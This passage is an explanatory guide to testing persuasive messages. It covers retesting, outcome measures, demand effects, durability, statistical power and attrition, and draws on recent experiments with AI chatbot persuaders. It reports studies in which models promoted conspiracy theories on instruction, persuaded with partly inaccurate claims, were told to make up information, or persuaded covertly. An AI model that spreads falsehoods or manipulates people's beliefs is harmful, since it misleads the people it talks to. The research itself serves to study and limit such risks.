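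Hewitt and colleagues also simulated what testing is worth to a Senate campaign, assuming that an advertisement costs $15,000 to make and a test costs $2.50 per participant. They found that campaigns should spend roughly 10% to 13% of their media budget on experiments. A campaign with $5 million would win about 15,000 more votes than the 25,000 it could expect without testing. This assumes that when advertisements move from a survey to a real campaign, the differences between their effects shrink in proportion to the average effect, which nobody has properly tested.

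### Retesting and shifting readers

The simplest way to check a winning message is to test it again on new people. The team should report the second score, because the first was inflated by the luck that helped the message win. If the team retests the top five and chooses the best of those, luck inflates the winner's score again, but by less. Retesting can also show whether an advantage lasts. Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed data on policy advertisements tested twice, six months apart, and found that those that did better the first time also tended to do better the second.

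A team with plenty of data can choose the winner in one part of the data and measure its effect in another, which retests it without recruiting anyone new. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did this to estimate how persuasive an AI could be with the best combination of model, prompt and post-training. They used the rest of the data to predict which 500 conversations would be most persuasive, then measured the effect in those. The effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. The model also made about four times as many claims in these conversations, and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

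Adaptive allocation puts more readers where they are most useful while the test is still running. One version, Thompson sampling, assigns each new participant to a message with a probability equal to the current chance that the message is the best. Poor messages soon stop using up participants. But a message that starts badly through bad luck gets few further readers to correct its low score, so the simple averages at the end are biased. Messages can also end up with different kinds of readers if, say, people who join at weekends like the charge more. The team can limit both problems by updating in batches, keeping a fixed share of people in the control group, and using each person's probability of assignment to weight the answers.

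It can do that only if it saves the probabilities. Swayable didn't save them, although it changed them only to keep its groups the right size. In 11 studies it also added or removed an advertisement partway through, so Hewitt and colleagues had to discard all the data collected after each change.

### Finding out what made a message work

When the best messages in a test share a feature, that feature may not be why they worked. Suppose the city's drafts that mention bus journey times raise support by four points on average and the others by two. The drafts that mention journey times may also be shorter and make fewer moral appeals, and either difference could account for the two points. *Message variability and heterogeneity* (2015) distinguishes the features a study defines and measures from all the others its messages contain. Random assignment makes the readers of each message similar,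 but the messages themselves can still differ in features the study didn't measure.

The campaign archive shows how unreliable these patterns can be. Research assistants coded the advertisements for features such as tone, messenger, emotion, use of facts and "pushiness". Of 39 comparisons across election types, only one gave consistent, significant results. In both sets of 2020 elections, pushier advertisements made candidates more popular but did not consistently win more votes. The coders had also agreed poorly on which advertisements were pushy. Together, the main features explained between 0% and 39% of the variation in effects on vote choice, depending on the election. The archive also contains only advertisements that campaigns chose to make. If campaigns use negative advertisements mainly when they have a damaging fact about an opponent, those advertisements will look more effective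 than negative advertisements would be in general.

The conversation experiments give stronger evidence of a link between information and persuasion, because the researchers randomly assigned the prompts. The facts-and-evidence prompt caused more persuasion than the basic one. It is less certain that the extra claims were the reason, since the prompt could also have changed the length, tone or relevance of the replies. Across prompts, the correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, but with only eight prompts the uncertainty interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also tested whether falsehoods were responsible by telling one model to make up information. The model was no more persuasive with this instruction than with the standard facts-and-evidence prompt. But this was a weak test, because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only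 2.5 percentage points.

Researchers have to assign a feature itself to find out whether it makes messages more persuasive. The city could take 25 drafts, write a version of each with the journey time and one without, and randomly assign readers to the versions. Comparing the two versions of each draft cancels out the other differences between drafts. Language models can write these pairs easily, but they may change more than they were asked to, so someone should check every pair. If adding the journey time makes a message longer, the other version needs a neutral sentence of similar length. The test still needs several drafts, because a feature may help one message and harm another.

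Some features of a text can't be edited without changing the rest of it, and sometimes researchers don't know which features to look for. Christian Fong and Justin Grimmer developed methods for these cases. In a 2016 paper, they randomly assigned people to read different candidate biographies and used half of the results to discover which features went with favourable reactions. They then estimated the effects of those features in the other half, to avoid mistaking a chance pattern in the first half for a real effect. In later work, they showed that randomly assigning texts is not enough to isolate a feature's effect if an unmeasured feature tends to accompany it. Researchers then have to measure and adjust for the other features likely to explain the result, or use many versions of each text that combine the features differently. Neither approach can rule out the influence of a feature that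 nobody thought of, so it is better to edit the feature of interest directly when possible.

### When studies disagree

A study that compares AI with human persuaders usually tests one or two models on a few topics, so its result has the same weakness as a test of one message. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* pooled 12 such comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, AI outperformed people by 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. But about 76% of the variation between the results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. An earlier version of the review, *The Persuasive Power of LLMs* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), covered eight studies and put that share at 65%. With this much variation, an average near zero can hide settings where AI does better and others where people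 do.

The reviewers tested whether the model, the domain, or the use of a conversation rather than a single message explained the differences between studies. None of these factors had a significant effect on its own. Together they accounted for 82% of the variation, but the analysis fitted six coefficients to only 12 results, and the reviewers warn that the figure may reflect overfitting, in which a statistical model matches the quirks of its data. One sign of this is that the analysis found GPT-3 models significantly more persuasive than GPT-4 models. The studies also measured different outcomes, and two of the 12 results were ratings of how effective the messages seemed, which are a poor guide to how much the messages change opinions.

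The reviewers' search ended in May 2025, and the newest model in their data was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their average therefore leaves out the 2026 experiments in which AI persuaders beat champion debaters, and it is a poor guide to how a current model would do against human persuaders on a new topic.

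## Choosing outcomes such as opinions, actions and lasting change

Message B raised support for the congestion charge by four points, measured a few minutes after people read it. A city that needs petition signatures this week, or votes in a referendum next spring, would want to know whether the message leads people to sign, or whether its effect lasts until the vote. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) object in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that most experiments in this field treat persuasion as a short-term change in attitude and neglect behaviour and lasting changes in belief. A team can choose from at least five outcomes, and a message may affect some but not others.

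| Outcome | Example for the congestion charge | What improves the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Factual belief | How many minutes would the charge cut from a typical bus journey? | A checkable answer, and different wording from the message |
| Policy support | Do you support a $10 weekday charge, from 0 to 100? | Several questions about the same specific policy |
| Intention | How likely are you to sign a petition for the charge this week? | A named action and a date |
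| Costly action | Signing a real petition or giving up part of a bonus payment | A real choice, counted only when the person completes it |
| Later behaviour | Donating or voting weeks afterwards | Records of what people did, rather than their memories |

### Asking about beliefs and opinions

A survey question has to match the claim the team wants to make. If the question is too broad, such as whether "something should be done about traffic", even people who want wider roads would agree. If it is too narrow, a small concession can be counted as a change of mind.

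Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, checked whether the way they measured belief could explain their results in experiments on conspiracy theories. Participants described a theory they believed and their evidence for it, and a model condensed both into one statement. Participants rated the statement from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true) before and after a chatbot argued against the theory. A lower rating might have meant only that someone had given up one piece of evidence, so the researchers left the evidence out of the statement for some participants. Others rated their belief before explaining their evidence, because explaining a belief can weaken it. The chatbot still reduced belief with each change.

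People can misread a question or react to a single word in it, so averaging several questions about one attitude cancels some of this noise. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured support for a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, with three questions. They asked whether the government should provide one, whether people would support $1,500 a month, and whether everyone should have a guaranteed income high enough to live on.

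Suppose the city asks three questions about the charge, and the answers to each have a standard deviation of 28 and a correlation of 0.6 with the answers to the others. The average of the three answers has a standard deviation of 24 (28 × √((1 + 2 × 0.6) ÷ 3)). If message B moves all three answers by four points, and the team compares only final answers, asking the two extra questions improves precision as much as recruiting 36% more people.

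The questions should measure the same attitude, though, and the team should also report them separately. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested a debunking chatbot days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024, and again after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025. In both experiments, the chatbot lowered three measures of conspiracy belief by 7 to 8 points each, compared with a chat on an irrelevant topic. Trust in the official explanation rose by 5.1 points in the Kirk experiment, but by a non-significant 2.4 points in the Trump one, perhaps because no clear official explanation existed yet. The Kirk experiment also measured support for political violence. The chatbot had no detectable effect on it, but support averaged only about 12 out of 100 in the control group,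 so it had little room to fall.

Voters can only say yes or no, so campaigners often prefer a yes-or-no result. One openly persuasive conversation moved responses on Velez and colleagues' three-question scale by 0.36 standard deviations. When the researchers counted support for the $1,500 payment as a yes vote and every other answer as a no, the effect was 21 percentage points. That figure is easier to grasp, but it ignores anyone who moved from strong to mild opposition. It is also less precise. The effect was about 13 times its standard error on the full scale and 10 times on the yes-or-no measure, which is equivalent to losing about 40% of the participants. A team can avoid this loss by using the full scale for its main analysis and the yes-or-no figure to explain the result.

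### Signing a petition

People can agree with a petition without signing it. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part more than once. Each person in the treatment group spent about seven minutes talking with a model that tried to get them to sign a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs. The control group discussed something neutral, such as recycling. The researchers counted people as having signed only if they entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates and clicked a button.

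The conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the September 2025 experiment and by 19.7 points in the March 2026 experiment. In the 2025 experiment, people also gave 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition. They were 11.3 points more likely to let that organisation keep money they had raised when they could switch it to another charity. They also did slightly more of a tedious clicking task that earned money for the organisation, but this result depended on a single petition about child poverty.

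In the 2026 experiment, the conversations raised support for the petitions by only 0.15 standard deviations. They raised signing by 19.7 percentage points, which is at least 0.39 standard deviations, because a yes-or-no outcome can't have a standard deviation above 50 points. In standard deviations, the effect on signing was more than twice the effect on support, so the conversations would have looked weak in a study that measured only opinions.

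Such a study might also have picked the wrong chatbot. Across the 2025 experiment's 15 conditions, which combined five models with three kinds of prompt, the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the 2026 experiment, it was 0.18.

Although the experiments had thousands of participants, the 2025 correlation is based on 15 data points and the 2026 correlation on 8. Their 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.47 to 0.55 and from about −0.60 to 0.79, respectively. The 2025 result makes a very close link unlikely but allows a moderate one, and the 2026 result excludes very little. Chance errors in each condition's effects would also have weakened any real correlation. Every condition was a conversation with a capable model, so the results may not apply to a choice between two leaflets. The petition experiments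 therefore have too few data points to overturn O'Keefe's finding that messages with larger effects on attitudes usually have larger effects on behaviour too, but they are a good reason to check whether it holds for AI conversations.

The results for the information strategy are firmer because they compare large groups of people. This strategy told the model to supply facts and evidence about the issue, which had worked well on opinions in Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' experiments. In 2025, it raised support for the petitions by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for randomly chosen prompts, but the effects on signing were about equal (12 and 13 points respectively). In 2026, it was again among the best strategies for changing opinions but came last for signing, at 16.2 points compared with about 20 for the others. With roughly 1,000 people per strategy, the margin of error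 on this gap is at most about 3.3 points, so the gap is probably real, though even the worst strategy produced many signatures. The best strategy for signing, at 23.7 points, let the model combine all the others. Helping people plan when and how they would act came next, at 21.2.

The changes in opinion and the extra signatures may also have come from different people. In exploratory analyses, opinions moved mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did. For example, facts might win over a van driver who does not support a congestion charge, while a bus commuter who already favours it may only need a reason to sign today. A city that wants signatures should therefore count them and include existing supporters in its test.

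Signing a petition takes very little effort, and the participants were paid to talk to the model. The experiments don't show whether a similar conversation would change someone's vote or persuade them to get vaccinated.

### What people believe and what they would post

Private belief and public expression can also respond differently to persuasion. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) measured belief. In the study, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with a model randomly assigned to argue for or against it. With the standard version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points out of 100 when the model promoted the theory and fell by 12.9 when it debunked it. Telling the model to use only accurate claims cut the promotion effect to 4.6 points, but debunking still lowered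 belief by 11.0.

These are before-and-after changes, since no group had a neutral conversation. Random assignment supports the gap of about 25 points between the two groups, but dividing that gap into a rise and a fall relies on earlier experiments, in which people who chatted about something unrelated barely changed their beliefs. Groups with similar average changes can also differ in how many people changed their beliefs by a large amount. With a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, 16% of people moved at least 40 points after debunking, compared with 7% after promotion.

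In the last of the four experiments, 1,272 people also wrote an imaginary social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. Five language models scored each post's stance, and the researchers used the median score. For 87% of a sample of posts, these scores agreed with a human coder about which side the post took.

Debunking reduced the proportion of people who would probably share a post supporting the theory by 23.9 percentage points, and raised the proportion who would post against it by 22.2 points. Promoting the theory had a much smaller effect on what people would post.

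| Model told to promote the theory | Change in belief (points) | Change in share who would post in favour (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | +8.8 (not significant) |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | +8.5 (not significant) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | +4.1 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | −20.8 |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when instructed to promote it. Debunking shifted posts 28 times as much as promotion did when the analysis included those conversations, but about three times as much when it included only conversations in which the model followed its instructions. The smaller ratio better reflects how people respond to the two kinds of argument.

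The researchers could not ethically ask people to spread conspiracy theories, so participants didn't publish anything. The researchers cite evidence that stated willingness to share predicts real sharing. They also argue that wanting to please them would have affected participants' beliefs and posts alike, so it can't explain the difference between the two. That seems right, but embarrassment might explain it. Writing a post in favour of a dubious theory for a researcher to read is more embarrassing than moving a slider towards it, and some people might write more freely for their friends.

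### Answering to please the researcher

Demand effects occur when participants work out what a researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. Persuasion tests look especially vulnerable because their purpose is easy to guess. A control group that reads no argument does not solve the problem.

Researchers can detect demand effects by revealing the hypothesis to a random subset of participants and checking whether the treatment effect grows. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, did this with five political science experiments and more than 12,000 participants. In one, people chose between news stories from different outlets. Some were first told that the researchers expected them to prefer outlets friendly to their own party, and others were told the opposite. Telling participants the hypothesis did not make them more likely to confirm it in any of the five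 experiments. Many could not identify the hypothesis afterwards, which suggests that inattention protects experiments from demand effects.

Mummolo and Peterson then offered some people 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. The offer increased the effects in two experiments by 14 and 5 percentage points among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. It made no detectable difference in samples from the survey company Qualtrics. Some experienced participants can evidently produce the result a researcher wants, but they don't seem to do so unless someone pays them to.

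Mummolo and Peterson also calculated a worst case. People who had guessed the purpose of one experiment without help showed an effect six points larger in the next, although the difference was not significant. They made up about 38% of the sample. If demand caused the whole difference, it would inflate the average effect by about 2.3 points (0.38 × 6). Mummolo and Peterson consider this too small to change most conclusions, except in studies of very small effects, which include many persuasion studies. A bias of 2.3 points would be more than half of message B's effect and more than twice message A's.

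*Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) describes a way to put limits on the bias by creating demand in both directions. Suppose the city tells some people that it expects high support for the charge and others that it expects low support. Readers of message B average 55 when told to expect high support and 52 when told to expect low support, while the control group averages 51 and 49. The smallest plausible effect of the message is 52 − 51 = 1 point, and the largest is 55 − 49 = 6 points. These limits assume that people's own guesses about what the city expects influence them no more than the explicit statements do.

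Across 11 standard tasks, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth found bounds on demand effects averaging 0.13 standard deviations, which would be 3.6 points on the congestion-charge scale. Other results are more reassuring. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) deliberately pushed participants in opposite directions but could not eliminate or reverse any of four classic effects. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports its null result from another 2,254 people. The review *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) concludes that good design is normally enough, and that researchers can calculate bounds where doubts remain.

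Few of these experiments involved a chatbot arguing with the participant. Costello, Pennycook and Rand ran a closer test, in which they told some participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds. The chatbot reduced conspiracy beliefs about as much in this group as in participants who weren't told. Participants eager to please should have changed their beliefs more after being told. But the announcement may also have made people wary, and the two reactions could have cancelled out.

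Asking the same question before and after a message might make the study's purpose more obvious to participants. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) found little sign that this distorts effects and recommended the design whenever possible. A later paper on *repeated measure designs in survey experiments* criticizes their conclusion for resting on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly professional survey-takers. A team can check for distortion in its own test by asking a random half of its participants the question only after the message. Measuring real actions also helps, because participants who want to please the researchers have to give up money or an email address to do so.

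### How much remains later

Measuring the effect after a delay makes politeness a less likely explanation for it and shows whether it lasts long enough to matter. The best delay depends on the decision. If the referendum is three weeks after the city's campaign, the city should ask people again after three weeks. If it doesn't know when the effect will matter, it can randomly assign each person to one of several follow-up dates. Following up with each person only once also prevents one follow-up from influencing the next.

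The usual summary is the share of the effect that remains:

share remaining = effect at follow-up ÷ immediate effect

The immediate and later effects both have to be measured as differences from the control group. Suppose message B's readers average 54 immediately and 54 again a month later, while a fall in traffic raises the control group's average from 50 to 53. The effect has dropped from four points to one, so only 25% remains, even though the readers' average hasn't changed. Both effects should also be measured in the same people, since those who return may have reacted differently from those who drop out.

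Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues followed up with their participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations in which AI had been more persuasive than debaters and canvassers. Among the 2,782 people who rated the policies again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, no longer distinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

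Other studies followed up much sooner. Velez and colleagues had a chatbot present either a positive or a balanced view of social media. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested a conversation designed to make people more aware that they might be wrong.

| What the AI changed | Delay | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | 2 weeks | 102% |
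| Views of social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Political opinions, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Political opinions, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

The 102% is uncertain because the interval for the change between the two measurements is wide. Anything from about half to one and a half times the original effect could have remained. The 60% is also rough because fewer people answered the later survey. The political results suggest that persuasion fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If 40% remained after one month and the loss continued at that rate, almost nothing would be left after ten months (0.4<sup>10</sup> is about 0.01%), but 14% remained. However, the two studies used different models and issues.

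Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to attribute to participants saying what researchers wanted to hear. This argument is good for the 1.9 points that remained but weaker for the 11 points that disappeared, which could have included some politeness as well as real persuasion that wore off.

Follow-ups with few participants can mislead. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), the difference between a persuasive and a neutral chatbot was 0.11 on an index of moral persuasion immediately afterwards and 0.13 two weeks later. With only about 50 people, the increase is not evidence that the effect grew. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports that a shift towards following moral rules partly decayed over two weeks, while a shift towards judging acts by their consequences did not change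 significantly. A significant change in one group and a non-significant change in another don't show that the groups differ, so researchers need to compare the two changes directly. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026) does this by comparing the decay after each persuasive conversation with the decay after a neutral one.

Some follow-ups measure beliefs about a new subject. Costello, Rabb and colleagues surveyed people from the Trump experiment again two months later, after a second apparent attempt on Trump's life. Those who had talked to the debunking chatbot were less likely to think that the truth about the new event would stay hidden. About a month after the Kirk experiment, the researchers asked 872 returning participants about a mass shooting at a Michigan church. They found no significant effect on conspiracy beliefs about the shooting, though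 general belief in conspiracies was 3.3 points lower. When researchers find no effect on a new subject, the original change may have faded, or it may have lasted without spreading. They could tell which by asking about the original theory again.

The researchers feared that the Kirk follow-up was too small, so they also calculated a persistence coefficient. This measures whether people whose conspiracy beliefs fell more during the original session had lower beliefs at follow-up, after adjusting for their starting beliefs. It uses changes from any cause, including changes in the control group, so it doesn't estimate the chatbot's effect. Another factor that affected people's beliefs both right after the conversation and a month later could produce the same pattern, and the researchers treat the result as only suggestive.

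A change in belief may also last without making people better judges of new claims. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people told true items from false ones more accurately while an AI helped them, but their accuracy on new items without the AI's help declined over four weeks. A team that hopes to teach a skill has to test people without the AI.

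Researchers usually can't measure how long harmful persuasion lasts. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had a second chatbot correct the false claims as soon as people had given their final ratings. With standard GPT-4o, the correction lowered belief by 15.4 points, to below its starting level. The participants needed that correction, but because of it, nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

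## Deciding how many people to test and analysing the results

Once the city has chosen an outcome, it has to decide how many people to test. If it tests too few, it may abandon a message that works. Statistical power is the probability that a test will give a significant result if the effect has a given size. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power with a two-sided 5% test, which can detect effects in either direction and gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no effect.

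With two groups of equal size, the number of people each group needs is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × s²(1 − r²) ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. As before, *s* is the standard deviation of people's answers (28), and *r* is the correlation between their first and final answers (0.8, or 0 if the city doesn't ask beforehand). *d* is the smallest effect the city wants to detect.

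| Aim | Calculation | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a 3-point effect from final answers only | 2 × 2.8² × 28² ÷ 3² | 1,370 |
| Detect a 3-point effect, also asking beforehand | 2 × 2.8² × 28² × 0.36 ÷ 3² | 490 |
| Separate two messages that differ by 1 point, also asking beforehand | 2 × 2.8² × 28² × 0.36 ÷ 1² | 4,430 |

The last test needs nine times as many people as the second because the number required is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. All three figures apply to particular messages, and a claim about the model that wrote them also has to allow for variation between messages.

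The original test of messages A and B, with 1,000 people per group, had only about a 26% chance of detecting A's one-point effect. Any significant result in A's favour would also have overstated the effect, because an estimate had to be at least about 1.5 points to reach significance.

*Power Rules* (Rainey, 2025) gives the shortcut that an experiment has 80% power to detect an effect 2.5 times its standard error. This applies to a one-sided test. A two-sided test at the 5% level has about 71% power to detect an effect of that size, and needs an effect of 2.8 standard errors to reach 80%.

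The city should set *d* at the smallest effect that would change its decision. A pilot study is a poor source for this number because, even with the earlier question, 50 people per group gives a margin of error of about 6.6 points. Pilots are more useful for measuring how much answers vary, and Rainey explains how to use one to predict the standard error of a larger study.

Yes-or-no outcomes need a different formula. To detect a rise in petition signing from 20% to 23%, the city would need about 2,940 people per group (2.8² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.23 × 0.77) ÷ 0.03²). If several messages share a control group, that group should be larger than the others because every comparison uses it. The best ratio of the control group's size to each message group's size is roughly the square root of the number of messages, so with four messages, the control group should be twice as large as each message group.

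### Adjusting for earlier opinion

The city can estimate message B's effect with a regression, which finds the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that best predict people's final answers:

final answer = a + b × message + c × first answer + error

Here *message* is 1 for everyone assigned to read message B and 0 for the control group, so *b* is the estimated effect. The coefficient *c* is how much of a one-point difference in first answers remains in the final answers. The constant *a* is the predicted final answer of someone in the control group who started at 0, and the error covers everything else, such as a passing mood or a misread question.

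If the control group averages 50 both times, and *a* is 10, *b* is 4 and *c* is 0.8, then someone who starts at 55 has a predicted final answer of 54 without the message (10 + 0.8 × 55) and 58 with it.

Including the first answer in the regression corrects for chance differences between the groups. If message B's readers started two points higher than the control group, they would finish 1.6 points higher even if the message did nothing, and the regression removes those 1.6 points. Including the first answer also reduces the unexplained spread, so the city needs fewer people.

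Some teams instead subtract each person's first answer from their final one and compare the average changes, which is the same as fixing *c* at 1. This requires about 11% more people than the regression if the correlation is 0.8, and is less precise than ignoring the first answers if the correlation is below 0.5.

### Whether asking beforehand changes the result

If people stick to their first answers, a message will look weaker than it is. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) found little sign of this in its six experiments.

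Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, checked this with nearly ten times as much data. They gave 13,163 Americans six experiments from earlier research and randomly selected four in which to measure each person's opinion twice. Measuring twice made the effects 20% smaller on average, with an interval from 11.5% to 28.5%.

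Jordan and colleagues still recommend the design for most purposes because it also cut standard errors by about half. In three of their experiments, each person saw only one version of the material, as in the city's. Effects in those three shrank by 21% on average and standard errors by 31% to 48%. If asking beforehand reduced a 3-point effect to 2.4 points, the city would need about 770 people per group instead of 490, still far fewer than 1,370.

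The shrinkage from asking beforehand matters more in a large test, because extra people reduce chance error but not bias. If the true effect is 3 points and asking beforehand shrinks it by 20%, asking only afterwards gives the more accurate estimate once each group has more than about 2,800 people. Rankings of messages are safer, since they stay the same if every effect shrinks by the same proportion. Moving the before and after questions further apart doesn't seem to help, since effects in Jordan and colleagues' data were very slightly smaller when more questions came in between.

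Extra questions also cost money. Diaz and Rossiter (2025), in *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design*, describe a five-minute survey that costs about $1,333 for 1,000 people. Four more questions add a minute, and the same budget then pays for only 833 people. With a correlation of 0.8, those 833 provide as much precision as about 2,300 people asked only afterwards, and the extra questions increase precision for the same budget at any correlation above about 0.4. The extra questions also don't seem to make people drop out. When Diaz and Rossiter randomly assigned people to shorter or longer versions of two single-session studies, fewer than 1% dropped out of any version.

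### When people drop out

Attrition can create an effect where none exists. Suppose message B does nothing, so both groups would average 50 if everyone answered. The message annoys the 100 most hostile of its 1,000 readers, whose support averages 10, and they quit before the final question. The remaining 900 average 54.4:

(1,000 × 50 − 100 × 10) ÷ 900 = 54.4

If nobody leaves the control group, the message appears to raise support by 4.4 points. Testing ten times as many people would produce the same false effect with a narrower interval. Adjusting for first answers removes only part of it. If first and later answers had a correlation of 0.8, the people who quit would have started at about 18 on average, and the adjustment would reduce the false effect to roughly 1.6 points.

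Researchers often ignore attrition, the loss of participants during a study. Lo, Renshon and Bassan-Nygate (2023), in *A Practical Guide to Dealing with Attrition in Political Science Experiments*, reviewed 131 articles in a journal devoted to experiments and found that 60% never mentioned it. Of the 33 that acknowledged losing people, only three clearly analysed the loss and accounted for it. Lo and colleagues recommend plotting drop-outs question by question for each group, to show whether people left before or after the treatment began. People who leave before the treatment don't unbalance the groups, but the results then apply only to the kind of person who stays.

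The city can try to get likely dropouts to leave before assignment by giving everyone the same task first. In a chatbot study, this could be a two-minute chat on a neutral subject. People who dislike typing or have a poor connection will tend to leave then, and those who continue will have already invested some effort. Lo and colleagues cite some evidence that such warm-up tasks reduce later dropout online. But a neutral task can't identify people who will leave because they object to the message.

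Anyone who stops reading the message should still get the final question. The city can then estimate the intention-to-treat effect by comparing everyone assigned to the message with everyone assigned to the control group, however much they read. If 80% of those assigned to message B read it and it moves those readers by four points, the intention-to-treat effect is 3.2 points. Dividing 3.2 by 0.8 gives the effect on readers, if the message doesn't affect people who don't read it and nobody in the control group sees it.

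Intention-to-treat analysis doesn't supply the answers of people who left the study altogether, but the city can calculate Manski bounds, the lowest and highest effects possible given the missing answers. If all 100 missing readers would have answered 0, the message group would average 49, and if all would have answered 100, it would average 59. With a control average of 50, the effect is between −1 and 9 points, a range that includes the true value of zero. The range is wide because each 1% of answers missing from one group adds a point to its width on a 100-point scale.

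Lee bounds can be narrower, but they require the assumption that the message affects attrition in only one direction, for instance by driving some people away and never persuading anyone to stay. The city compares the 900 remaining readers with the control group twice, first without the control group's 100 lowest answers and then without its 100 highest. If the removed answers average 10 and 90 respectively, the bounds are 0 and 8.9 points. They apply only to people who would have answered whichever group they were in. Both kinds of bounds also need a margin for chance.

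Following up with some of the missing people can narrow the range much further. The city could choose 50 of the 100 at random and offer them extra money to answer one question. If 40 replied, the Manski bounds would be two points apart instead of ten.

### Excluding people after assignment

Researchers can cause the same bias themselves by dropping people who skipped the message, failed a question about it or didn't finish a chat. They usually do this to measure how the message affects people who received it. Random assignment makes the full groups comparable, but the people left after these exclusions may differ between groups.

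Excluding people who leave early can bias the result even when completion rates are similar. Suppose 1,000 people are assigned to a chatbot that argues for the charge and 1,000 to a neutral chat. The chatbot has no effect, and support averages 50 in both groups. In the first group, 200 opponents, whose support averages 20, leave early. In the second, 200 people whose support averages 50 leave out of boredom. Although 80% finish in each group, the finishers average 57.5 in the first and 50 in the second, a false effect of 7.5 points.

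*How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) reviewed 75 political science experiments from leading journals. In 35 of them, researchers had excluded people or adjusted the results based on something the treatment could have affected.

Montgomery and colleagues showed how badly splitting a sample by answers given after the treatment can distort results. They asked about 1,200 people whether a Colorado judge should keep her seat. Telling people that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee reduced support by 0.21 on a four-point scale. After the treatment, people also rated the judge's politics, and the researchers split the sample by how close that rating was to each person's own politics. The information then appeared to raise support by 0.26 among people close to the judge and lower it by 0.46 among the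 rest. The information had made her seem more conservative, so the people who counted as close to her were more conservative in the treatment group than in the control group.

Jordan and colleagues had a similar problem when they investigated why the effects were smaller. Among people who correctly reported whether their answer had changed, asking beforehand shrank effects by about 54%, compared with 2% among everyone else. Perhaps people who remember their first answer feel pressure to repeat it. But the treatment made people more likely to misreport whether their answer had changed, so Jordan and colleagues treat this comparison as only suggestive.

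Teams can avoid the problem by checking attention and excluding inattentive people before assignment. They should also ask beforehand about any traits they plan to use in the analysis, though the questions might change how people read the messages. For example, asking whether someone drives to work might lead that person to read message B as a driver. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) analyses the trade-off between this risk and the bias from asking afterwards.

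### Planning the analysis and counting comparisons

Preregistration means filing a dated plan before collecting any data. The plan should give the main outcome and comparison, the number of participants, the regression, and the rules for exclusions and missing answers. Without a plan, a team can try several reasonable analyses and report whichever looks best. A team can still depart from its plan, but readers can tell when it does. Jordan and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that measuring opinions twice would not bias the effects, and their data contradicted it. They also stated where they replaced a planned analysis with a simpler one.

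The plan should also say when recruitment will end. If a team checks the results after each fifth of the sample and stops as soon as they are significant, its false-positive rate rises from 5% to about 14%. Sequential analysis lets a team check early by requiring stronger evidence at each check.

Testing many messages raises the false-positive rate in the same way. If 20 messages have no effect and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Corrections for this use the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the message had no effect.

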